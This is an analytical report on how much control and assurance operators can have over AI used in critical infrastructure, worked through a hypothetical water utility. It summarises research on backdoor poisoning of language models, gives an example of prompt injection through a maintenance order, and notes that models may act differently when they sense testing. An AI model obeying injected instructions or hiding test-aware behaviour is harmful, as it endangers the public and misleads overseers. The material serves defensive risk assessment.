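In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. The European Union had put Nayara under sanctions on 18 July. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that employees lost access to official email and to company data they needed for daily operations. Nayara, which owns about 8% of India's refining capacity according to S&P Global, complained that Microsoft had acted on its own interpretation of the sanctions.

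Nayara took Microsoft to court in Delhi and used an Indian provider, Rediff, so that its staff could communicate. Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Microsoft restored the services within days and Nayara withdrew its petition. Nayara also cut its refinery's output during this period, but it did so because it lacked fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts. The case is therefore evidence that an operator can suddenly lose access to office software and its own data, but not that a cut-off stopped a plant. It also involved three legal systems, because an American company suspended service to an Indian one over European sanctions. An operator that had checked only American and Indian law might have missed the risk.

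A larger cut-off came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national anywhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 p.m. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all customers that same day, including Americans. Its other models were unaffected.

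A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but thought this did not justify recalling the model. About two weeks later, the government let the company supply some "trusted" American firms again, as South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports. Wider access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

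If Aldermere's agent had used one of these models, the utility would have lost it for about 19 days, or 456 hours. The supplier promises no more than 44 hours of downtime a year, but contracts often excuse a supplier that is obeying a government. The 30 days' notice would not have helped either. Staff would have had to write 76 schedules themselves or let the pumps follow the reservoir level. But if Aldermere had already tested one of Anthropic's other models, it could have switched that evening.

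Buying from a domestic supplier would not have protected an American utility from this order. A copy of the model on the utility's own server would have kept working, though the government could have ordered the utility to stop using it. Anthropic named no infrastructure operator in its statement, and neither cut-off is known to have interrupted water, power or fuel. The two cases are good evidence that a cut-off can come without notice and last for weeks, but they are too few to show how often an operator should expect one.

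### Who can read or change the data

Aldermere trains the dosing model on past records, and both kinds of AI work from live information about the plant.

People who can read these data can learn how to attack the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that collecting operational data in one place helps intruders plan more targeted damage. Five years of Aldermere's readings would show how quickly the residual falls in a storm and at what hour the reservoirs are lowest. The agent's supplier sees some of these data in every request. Suppliers may have good reasons to keep what they see. For example, Anthropic required customers' data for Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards.

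Someone who can alter a model's training data may be able to make it behave badly without attacking anything else. This is called poisoning. For example, lowering the chlorine use recorded in Aldermere's 12 readings from warm storms could teach the model to underdose in such weather, while hardly changing its average accuracy.

Language models are also vulnerable to small amounts of bad data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. The number stayed about the same across model sizes, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. An attacker would therefore not need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be much harder for a large model.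 The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the experiment did not establish whether 250 documents could teach a much larger model something subtler, such as underestimating how much water a town will need.

Adding clean data to counter poisoned fine-tuning data can backfire. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) reports tests on small models in which some poisoned data that had little effect alone created a backdoor once the researchers added clean, contrasting examples.

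This research supports operator control of the dosing model's data much more strongly than local hosting of language models. Aldermere can limit who may edit the historian, keep a copy that nobody can change, and compare the two before each retraining. But it cannot check the vast body of text used to train its agent, and hosting the trained model on site would not remove a backdoor.

Live data need protection wherever the models run. If a contractor who remotely maintains the cloudiness sensor left it stuck at 5 units and a storm arrived, the controller would accept the reading as normal, and the model might leave the dose too low. The agent also reads maintenance orders, so anyone who can file one could hide an instruction in it, such as to treat a working pump as broken. Security specialists call this prompt injection. An operator that controls its server but not its sensor accounts or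 its maintenance system is still exposed to these problems.

### Fixed versions and silent updates

Suppliers often offer a language model under both a general name, which leads to the newest version, and a dated name, which leads to one particular version. Choosing the dated name is called version pinning. Without it, Aldermere may get a silent update, after which the agent behaves differently although nobody at the utility has changed anything.

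Even when the model is pinned, the supplier can still change the hidden instructions that the agent receives, the filters that block some answers, or the tool that searches Aldermere's documents. Sharma wants a record of every such change, and thinks a customer lacks real control if restoring the earlier state depends on the supplier's goodwill. Aldermere could check for changes itself by giving the agent data from the same 20 past days every week. Staff would compare only the pump times and reservoir levels, because language models vary their wording.

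Suppliers also eventually withdraw old versions, so the length of the notice period matters. Aldermere tests a new model by having it schedule 200 past days. If staff can review ten of those schedules each working day, the test takes four weeks. A 30-day notice would leave them two days to respond to a failure. With 90 days, they could report the problem, wait for a correction and repeat the test.

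### What holding the weights gives

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. An operator with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer, including on a machine with no outside connection. The operator can also keep the same version for years, test it at will and train it further on local data.

Weights don't include the training data or explain why the model gives a particular answer. Having them doesn't necessarily give the operator lasting permission to use the model, as Lboukili's example of the deleted model shows. The operator also needs other software to run the model, and Sharma warns that open weights may remove one dependency while adding several. Tracing a system's behaviour depends partly on signatures on the model file and records of those other components.

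In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The companies like these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs consider their use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

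Their examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which don't run critical infrastructure, but the recommendation would directly affect operators that do. If Aldermere ran a Chinese model on a disconnected server, the developer couldn't switch it off or read the reservoir levels. The model could still contain a backdoor. An American model trained on public web pages could too, though operators might reasonably worry more about a developer whose government is hostile to theirs.

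A ban therefore seems easiest to justify for agents that act without approval or write code for controllers, and harder to justify when staff and software both check a model's schedules. An operator should still take the chairs' warning about slow removal seriously. If the government did impose a ban, a utility that had built its work around one of these models would have to stop using it, even if it held the weights.

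### What control costs

The clearest drawback is that the operator may have to use a weaker model. SC Media UK quotes Tristan Shortland, a technology executive, saying that "sovereignty doesn't automatically create capability". Suppose staff approve the hosted agent's schedules on 196 of 200 past days, but a local model's on only 184. At those rates, staff would have to correct the local model's schedules on about 29 days a year instead of seven, with more chances to miss a bad one. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting argues that a business with local hosting and interchangeable models may have operational sovereignty, but its country still depends strategically on others if foreign companies control the best models.

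Local systems may also get security fixes later than a shared service, which a supplier can repair for all its customers at once. If Aldermere updates its server once a month, a newly published flaw stays open for about 15 days on average. Disconnecting the server from outside networks reduces the danger, but somebody still has to carry updates in and could bring in an infected laptop. The freedom to refuse an update can be dangerous too, if an operator uses it to put off repairs.

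Operator control also requires skilled staff. Lboukili observes that organisations without internal expertise tend to keep systems longer than they should. A utility of Aldermere's size might have one engineer who can retrain the dosing model. If that engineer left, the utility would still fully own the model but be unable to change it. Several small utilities could share specialists, though they would then depend on each other.

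Local hosting can also concentrate risk. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit data centres in Russia belonging to the country's largest bank, its main social network and the technology company Yandex. The Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) describes lasting disruption to banking, location services and AI chatbots, and most experts expected repairs to take months if not years. Few utilities are in a war, but a burst pipe could destroy both Aldermere's server and its only copy of the dosing model. A second site would help most if no single event could disable both sites.

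Defenders of operator control can reply that most of these costs come from trying to control everything. Lboukili would match the degree of control to the risk, and SiliconANGLE's *Sovereign AI* (2026) likewise argues that the right design depends on the workload and the consequences of losing control. This position is easier to defend than Henderson's demand that nothing should cross a border, but it requires each operator to work out which powers it needs.

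### Five powers for an operator

An operator that relies on AI for an essential service must at least be able to refuse a change, restore an earlier version, export its data, disconnect the AI and leave the supplier. It can do all of this without owning a data centre. Aldermere already has most of these powers for its dosing model, but few for its agent.

| Power | Dosing model | Language-model agent |
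|---|---|---|
| Refuse a change | Let nobody install a new version without approval from the head of water quality | Pin the version; negotiate 90 days' notice |
| Restore a version | Keep the last approved model and its settings at a second site | Have the supplier keep the old version available for 90 days after a change |
| Export data | Obtain the training code and records from the developer | Copy inputs, schedules and staff decisions every night, before the supplier deletes them |
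| Disconnect | Switch to the fallback dose | Block the connection; staff set the target residual at 0.6 and pumps follow the reservoir level |
| Leave | Secure a permanent right to use and retrain the model | Keep the 200 test days; try another supplier's model on them every year |

An operator may be unable to use a power that exists only in a contract when it needs to. British MPs have urged the government to use a break clause in its contract with Palantir, the American company that supplies a data platform to the National Health Service. They also want a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. The clause gives the health service a right to leave, but without a plan nobody knows how much leaving would cost or how long it would take. Sharma recommends rehearsing both an exit and a period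 without the supplier. Aldermere could block the agent for one week each year and have staff run the pumps.

The agent's supplier might refuse to give a small customer 90 days' notice or keep an old version for it. Aldermere could then look for a cloud company that offers fixed versions, or accept the shorter notice and rely on staff while it tests each new model. It can do this because the agent only advises, and the utility can supply safe water without it for weeks with some extra electricity and work. Bringing the agent in-house would probably cost more than it was worth, unless Aldermere let the agent run the pumps without approval or the staff who can write a schedule retired without being replaced.

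## How much reliability testing and operating experience can show

Aldermere needs its dosing model to set no more than about one unsafe dose a year. The relay's rating depends on that limit, which is also the top claim in the utility's assurance case. Engineers who would confine AI doubt that anyone can show in advance that a learned model fails so rarely. Advocates of the assurance case think that tests and other evidence together can show this. Arithmetic partly determines how much the tests can contribute.

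### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given *p* with confidence *C*, a tester needs a run so long that a model this bad would complete it with a probability of only 1 − *C*:

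(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing gives the number of trials:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence the numerator of the fraction is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is almost exactly −*p*, so the answer is about 3/*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 trials | 95% | About 3,000 trials |
| 1 in 10,000 trials | 99% | About 46,000 trials |
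| 1 unsafe dose a year at Aldermere | 95% | About 105,000 doses, or three years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 95% | About 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

Here 95% confidence means that a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass the test only one time in 20. Bloomfield and Rushby want an assurance case to state both how rarely the system fails and how confident its writers are in that estimate, because a low estimate is of little use if confidence in it is also low.

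Aldermere planned a three-month trial of about 8,700 decisions. Even with no unsafe doses, the trial would rule out only models that set more than 12 a year. In the full three-year test, even a good model could set an unsafe dose. A model that set one every ten years on average would have a 26% chance of doing so during the test. One unsafe dose would not disqualify the model, but Aldermere would then need about 4.7 years of testing in total, with no second unsafe dose, to support the same claim.

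Littlewood and Rushby apply this reasoning to IEC 61508, the functional safety standard. If software ran for nearly 500,000 hours (about 57 years) without a failure, that would give 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in 100,000 hours. That failure rate meets only the lowest level the standard recognises.

### Two warnings from 1993

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot verify the most demanding reliability targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel until one failed would still take about 114 years.

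Fixing faults as testing finds them does not make the required testing time practical. In one program that the NASA researchers examined, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the flight computer's standard, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running.

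Writing a program several times and taking a majority vote of the versions' outputs also helps less than it seems to. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when researchers ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for every programmer.

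Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean run should mean to someone with no other knowledge of the system. After a time *t₀* without failure, the chance of surviving a further time *t* is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. By the same reasoning, it must run for a billion hours without failure before it has an even chance of lasting a billion more.

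Butler and Finelli considered two alternatives, accepting a lower requirement or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and liked neither. Aldermere has in effect accepted a lower requirement. A limit of one unsafe dose a year is about one in 9,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. The best argument for confinement from reliability statistics is that, without the relay to catch most of the errors, the limit would be one unsafe dose in 1,000 years, and the test would have to run for 3,000 years without one.

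Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that makes decisions infrequently but computes each one quickly can be tested much faster than real time. If Aldermere's model takes a tenth of a second to produce a dose, a computer could run 105,000 decisions in three hours. However, the test would need 105,000 realistic sets of river conditions with known right answers, and collecting those from the river takes three years.

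### Starting with other evidence

Testers usually know something about a system before they run it. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior probability and update it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini warn that these methods cannot close a very large gap between the reliability that testing shows and the reliability required. Someone who has 1,000 hours of testing and wants to show a median life of a million hours must more or less believe that figure before testing begins. A developer's good record also adds little. If a method has succeeded in all ten projects that used it, an observer who started from ignorance should put the chance of success in an eleventh at only 11 in 12.

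For a moderate reliability target, prior evidence can save a lot of time. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), in which Adelard reviews ONR's principles, describes a cautious way to use this evidence, called conservative Bayesian inference. Experts state only the part of their belief they can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst about the rest.

Suppose Aldermere's laboratory tests and data checks justify 80% confidence that the model sets no more than one unsafe dose in ten years, a standard ten times stricter than it needs. In the worst case consistent with that belief, a good model only just meets the stricter standard and a bad one only just misses the limit of one a year, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After *T* years without an unsafe dose, the odds that the model is within the limit are:

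(0.8 / 0.2) × e^(−0.1T) / e^(−T)

Under the model, reaching 95% confidence (odds of 19 to 1) takes 21 months instead of the three years the simple formula requires. With 90% prior confidence, it would take ten months. With 50%, it would take 3.3 years, slightly longer than with the simple formula, because the method uses very pessimistic assumptions about anything the experts did not specify.

The shorter test is justified only if others can check the basis for the 80%. An engineer who picked the figure because the model seemed good would have shortened the test by assuming its result. Earlier forms of the method also covered only tests without failures, which suits a reactor's shutdown system better than a learned model. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to systems that sometimes fail, using autonomous vehicles as its example.

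### Storms, updates and missing conditions

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and the conditions match real use, none of which is true at Aldermere's plant.

A 12-hour storm produces 48 dosing decisions, all made in much the same water. At ten storms a year, a three-year test includes 1,440 storm decisions. If these were independent, a test with no unsafe doses would rule out a rate above one unsafe dose per 480 decisions. But they come from only 30 storms, and 30 storms without an unsafe dose rule out only failure rates above about one storm in ten.

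*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that if an assessor doubts that the tests are independent and reasons conservatively, confidence in the system rises with the first failure-free tests, peaks, and then falls towards zero. It falls because similarity between the tests eventually becomes a better explanation for a very long run without failures than a system that rarely fails. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that assessors should have enough other evidence before they begin testing, because otherwise the testing may be futile.

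Updates can cause a more ordinary problem by replacing a model before its testing is finished. If Aldermere retrained its dosing model every year, no version would complete the three-year test. The problem would be worse for the agent if its supplier changed the language model every three months. Each version would draft about 365 schedules, and even a perfect record would rule out only a failure rate above one in 120. An operator can carry over some confidence from the old version, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They add that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount. Operators therefore have good reason to refuse updates they have not tested.

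A test can also miss some conditions entirely, such as Aldermere's warm storms. If these arrive at random about once in five years, as its records suggest, a three-year test has a 55% chance of including none, and a clean result would then give no evidence about the most dangerous weather. According to ONR's review, this problem is worse for learned models than for ordinary software, because they combine so many detailed inputs that testers cannot easily sample them all, and a defect can lie between two test cases that both pass.

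### Forecasting record-breaking weather

Weather models provide an unusually large test of how learned systems handle events beyond their training data. Their performance in such events matters to infrastructure because grid operators use weather forecasts to plan for demand, and they have the least power to spare during a record heatwave.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They defined a record as a reading beyond anything seen at that place in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the years that supplied most of the AI models' training data. On a global grid, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records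 in 2020, though one heatwave can produce many records in neighbouring squares.

The AI models were mostly better than HRES on ordinary days, but on record days HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length. The gap was widest in forecasts for the next few days. The AI models' errors also grew almost in step with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were capped near the old extreme. The AI models tended to miss the same events, so a grid operator who checked one AI forecast against another would gain less than expected.

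Other researchers think the comparison was unfair. The AI models in the study give a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, which leads them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If 34°C and 40°C are equally likely, such a model forecasts 37°C. A single run of a physics model simulates one possible outcome, so it may forecast 40°C. Judging forecasts only on days when a record was broken therefore favours whichever system predicts extremes more often, even if it also gives more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tried to allow for this by repeating the test on cases where both kinds of model forecast a record, and the physics model HRES still did better.

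In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used the same three AI models and the same year, but first converted each forecast into a range of probabilities. GraphCast and Fuxi then gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, even for record-breaking events. The conversion used the 2020 observations, which a forecaster would not have had. The result therefore shows how much information the forecasts contained, but an operator at the time might have been able to use less of it.

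Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, avoided the conversion by testing AI models that produce probabilities directly. They compared two of them, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with the European centre's ensemble, which runs its physics model 50 times to show a spread of outcomes. These are the results for record heat over land in 2022:

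| Forecast | Improvement over the raw ensemble three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Raw physics ensemble | None | 39–45% |
| Physics ensemble with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The middle column uses the Brier score, which measures how close the forecast probabilities came to what happened. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than in all 50 physics forecasts, even those made 12 hours ahead.

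These results are closer to what a grid operator needs, since planning for a heatwave depends on how likely it is. But they cover one variable in one year, and they depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used the European centre's operational estimates of the weather and ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that many AI models learn from. The two sources had 795,818 and 622,799 heat records for 2022, but only 317,268 in common. Against ERA5, the AI models' advantage became inconsistent. It returned, though smaller, against readings from 5,778 weather stations, where the AI models missed 50–52% of records entirely and the physics ensemble missed 62–63%.

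Physics models are therefore no longer generally better at record heat, at least for forecasts that give probabilities. The evidence on record cold and wind is less settled. A grid operator should still distrust any single-valued AI forecast of a peak and check the probabilities against readings from its own stations. It should also keep running a physics-based forecast alongside, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. The models' average scores would not have shown any of these findings.

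### Waymo's driving record

If tests before deployment show so little, an operator might instead deploy the system and count its failures. The strongest case for this approach comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 841 fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%.

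Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, a difference much too large to be luck. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, a reduction of 55, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 58. A count as small as three could be partly luck, but even if the cars' true average were closer to nine, the reduction would still be 84%. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over this distance, too few for a precise comparison.

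The company did this analysis itself, but outsiders have examined earlier data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers, covers 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles. The institute's researchers judged that only 22% were serious enough for a human driver to have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. The researchers had to sort the crashes because companies must report minor bumps that people usually ignore, so a raw count would have made the cars look much worse.

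Waymo could learn from operating experience partly because it had a human baseline. Police and insurers have recorded crashes for decades, so analysts can estimate how often average drivers would have crashed in the same cities. The baseline covers only surface streets, so it would not be a fair standard for freeways, and crash counts leave out other failures, such as cars blocking a road during a power cut. Aldermere has no comparable figure for how often water-treatment staff choose an unsafe dose.

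The record also comes from a very large number of small exposures. Each trip puts a few people at risk, and a mistake in Phoenix does not cause crashes in Atlanta. A national grid is closer to a single exposure, so its operator cannot compare blackouts across thousands of separate grids.

Estimating Waymo's injury crash rate required society to tolerate about 185 injury crashes. If those crashes are acceptable, it is because human drivers would have caused many more. No regulator would let a water utility accumulate a similar number of poisonings to estimate their rate.

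Aldermere can imitate part of the method. An underestimate of 0.1 milligrams per litre does no harm and might happen every week, so the utility could count such errors and compare them with those of the constant dose it used before. Unsafe doses that the relay catches don't harm the public, but engineers can still count them as failures and learn from them. The weak point is inferring the risk of large errors from the number of small ones. If a worn sensor causes the small errors and warm storms would cause the large ones, the number of small errors could fall without large ones becoming any less likely.

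### Agents that succeed most of the time

Language-model agents can fail today at a task they completed yesterday, so a single score can mislead. An agent that completes a task on 90% of runs has only a 43% chance of completing it on all of eight independent runs (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). Aldermere's agent produces four schedules a day. If each has a 98% chance of being acceptable, as the 196 approvals out of 200 suggest, the chance of a week without a bad schedule is 57%.

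Two agents with the same average failure rate can also fail in different ways. One might fail at random on a tenth of all runs. Another might always succeed on nine days out of ten and always fail on the tenth, perhaps when two pumps are out for maintenance. Running the agent eight times on each past day would tell them apart. The utility could then deal with random failures by drafting several schedules and comparing them, and with systematic ones by having staff write the schedule on the kind of day when the agent fails. With 200 runs, though, Aldermere could test only 25 different days this way, and would learn less about unusual days.

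In February 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University proposed 12 measures of this kind in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The measures cover consistency between runs, resistance to small changes in a task, how predictable failures are, and how much harm they do. The researchers tested 14 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Stronger models have come out since, so an operator should repeat the measurements on the version it will use. A model may also behave differently when it picks up signs that it is being tested, which weakens the evidence from any such measurement.

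### What a proof about a neural network covers

Formal verification uses a program to prove that a neural network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range, rather than testing a sample of inputs. This is possible because many networks consist of units that output either zero or a straight-line function of what they receive. A solver can treat each unit as a choice between two cases and either find an input that breaks the limits or prove that none exists.

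Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) applied this to electricity grids in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*. Grid operators regularly solve the optimal power flow problem, which is to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading any line. A trained neural network can estimate the answer much faster than a conventional program can calculate it. On model grids with up to 300 connection points, the researchers searched for the worst overload such a network could cause anywhere in a given range of demand. This overload was up to ten times as large as the worst that ordinary sampling had found. The worst overloads tended to occur at the edge of the range, and training the network on a wider range of demand than it would face in use reduced them.

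A result like this is stronger than a test with no failures, since it also holds for inputs that nobody tried. But it applies only to the equations used to describe the grid. That simplified description leaves out voltage, and a real line could still overload if its actual rating were lower than the one in the description. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that any proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that the description may be wrong. The number of cases can also grow exponentially with the number of units, so the method suits small networks best.

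Aldermere's dosing model is small enough that engineers could try to prove that, within the operating envelope, its estimate of chlorine use never falls as the water gets cloudier or warmer. The proof would cover warm storms, which barely appear in the training data. It would not show how steeply the estimate should rise, which the utility can learn only by measuring real water. The first obstacle to a similar proof for the agent is that nobody can write an equation for what makes a pump schedule good.

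## Whether behaviour can be traced across layers

Tests and proofs don't catch every fault, so Aldermere will sometimes learn that its AI was wrong only when the relay closes the outlet. The reservoirs then run down while the staff decide whether they can safely switch the AI back on. If a sensor is dirty, they could clean it and restart within the hour. If the model has learned something false about the river, it should stay off until engineers have retrained it. If there has been an intrusion, restarting would let the intruder influence the pumps again. All three faults can produce the same low reading at the outlet.

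To tell these faults apart, the staff need a trace, which is a set of linked records running from the input to the physical effect. A trace also lets the utility learn from near misses, when the relay closes the outlet in time. If customers fell ill, a court would have to divide the blame among the utility, the agent's supplier and the contractor who maintains the sensors, and each would have a motive to blame the others.

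### One wrong dose, traced backwards

Suppose the residual at the outlet drops to 0.15 milligrams per litre at 03:40 and the relay closes the outlet. The water took 30 minutes to cross the contact tank, so it entered at 03:10, when the dose was 1.3. The dosing model had set that dose at 03:00 by predicting that the water would use up 0.9 and adding a target residual of 0.4. The water actually used up 1.15.

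| Layer | Record needed | Who holds it | What Aldermere cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical effect | Outlet residual, the relay's action, a water sample tested by hand | Aldermere | Whether the dose was too low or the analyser was wrong |
| Controller command | The dose ordered and the flow through the dosing pump | Aldermere | Whether the pump delivered what the controller ordered |
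| Approval | Who accepted the target of 0.4, when, and what their screen showed | Aldermere | Whether a person, the agent or an intruder lowered the target |
| Model output | The dosing model's prediction; the agent's draft | Aldermere; the supplier | Whether the mistake arose in a model or after it |
| Input | The readings the dosing model used; the agent's full prompt and the documents it retrieved | Aldermere; the supplier, for 30 days | Whether a model reasoned badly or had false information |
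| Model version | A fingerprint of each model, its settings and the agent's hidden instructions | Aldermere; the supplier | Whether the model that failed is the one that passed the tests |
| Training data | Each data set and a history of changes to it | Aldermere; the language model's developer | Whether missing or altered records taught the model the mistake |

The hand-tested sample confirms the low residual, and the pump delivered the dose the controller ordered. The investigator finds in the approval record that a night-shift worker accepted a target of 0.4 at 00:05, although the utility's rule forbids any target below 0.6.

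The dosing model's input was wrong too. The model had received a cloudiness of 8 units, but a technician finds dirt on the sensor and measures 12 by hand. Because the model is deterministic, engineers can run it again with the corrected reading, and it predicts 0.1 more chlorine use. They can then calculate what the residual would have been in each case:

| | Target of 0.6 | Target of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
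| Clean sensor | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Dirty sensor | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The relay closes the outlet at values below 0.3, so the usual target would have prevented the closure, but a clean sensor would not have. The model's prediction was 0.25 too low, within the error of 0.3 that its assurance case allows. Without the approval record, Aldermere might have spent months retraining a model that had met its requirement, while the control-room software kept accepting targets of 0.4.

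An investigator can move between layers quickly if the software gives each decision a number and attaches it to every later record, from the model's output to the pump's flow. The relay is too simple to carry such a number, so the investigator has to make the last link by comparing timestamps.

The agent's behaviour is harder to trace. The supplier deletes the prompt after 30 days, so investigators who start later cannot find out why the agent drafted 0.4 unless Aldermere has kept its own copy. Only the language model's developer has the training data, and even the developer may be unable to link an answer to particular documents.

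Adelard points out that assurance for a model that keeps learning while in use has to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, and considers this infeasible in most cases. To trace such a model's behaviour, Aldermere would have to save a copy of it at each decision. At 10 megabytes a copy, this would take about 350 gigabytes a year, which is affordable, but nobody would have tested any of the copies.

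### The failed alarms of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. AI had no part in it, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes in detail how control room operators lost track of the state of their grid, and how hard it was to work out afterwards what had happened.

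The alarm and logging software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 14:14. It had stalled while processing one alarm, and new data built up until the memory set aside for them overflowed. The control-room staff did not notice because the system did not alert them when its alarms failed. The rest of the system went on collecting valid readings and sending them to neighbouring organisations. At 14:32 one neighbour, American Electric Power, phoned about a FirstEnergy line that had disconnected and reconnected. FirstEnergy had no alarm or log of the event, and its staff dismissed the report.

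At 14:41 the main server failed. Its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a back-up server, which failed 13 minutes later. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid readings, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. The computer support staff restarted the main server at 15:08. Its start-up checks showed every expected program running, so the staff believed they had fixed it, but the alarms were still frozen. They did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving, and they did not hear of the problem until 15:42. By then three major lines had failed after touching trees.

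Operators of AI can guard against a similar failure with fairly little effort. When a dosing model stops updating, its output looks much as it would if the river had stopped changing, so Aldermere could have its logging software write a test entry every minute and sound a separate alarm if one is missing. After any restart, staff could enter a false reading outside the limits and check that the alarm appears on the screen. This would test the alarm itself, whereas FirstEnergy's checks had shown only that the alarm program was running.

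The investigators then had to work through thousands of data items to put events in order. Many organisations had time-stamping recorders but had not set them to a common time standard. When the investigators asked about independently owned generators, they found that the organisations responsible for each area had often not recorded whether a generator was running or how much power it produced. Some said the data they did have were commercially sensitive.

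Even a timestamped log entry could be ambiguous. The log from one FirstEnergy desk mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the investigators could not tell whether somebody wrote this at the time or added it later. They therefore could not establish whether the staff were unaware of the failure or one person knew about it for nearly two hours before the blackout and apparently told nobody.

Physical evidence filled some of the gaps. The first of the three lines was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it failed, so overheating could not explain the failure. Investigators found tree remains and burn marks at the location indicated by the line's protection data, and ruled out earlier outages as the cause. A model's mistake leaves no similar physical evidence, so if nobody recorded what the dosing model received at 03:00, investigators will have nothing to examine at the plant the next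 morning.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recommended that regulators require GPS-synchronised recorders at every kind of facility whose data an investigator might need. It also wanted companies to keep data from automated systems for a minimum period.

### Missing data in the Iberian inquiry

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European power system in over 20 years. A 49-member expert panel investigated and published its final report in March 2026.

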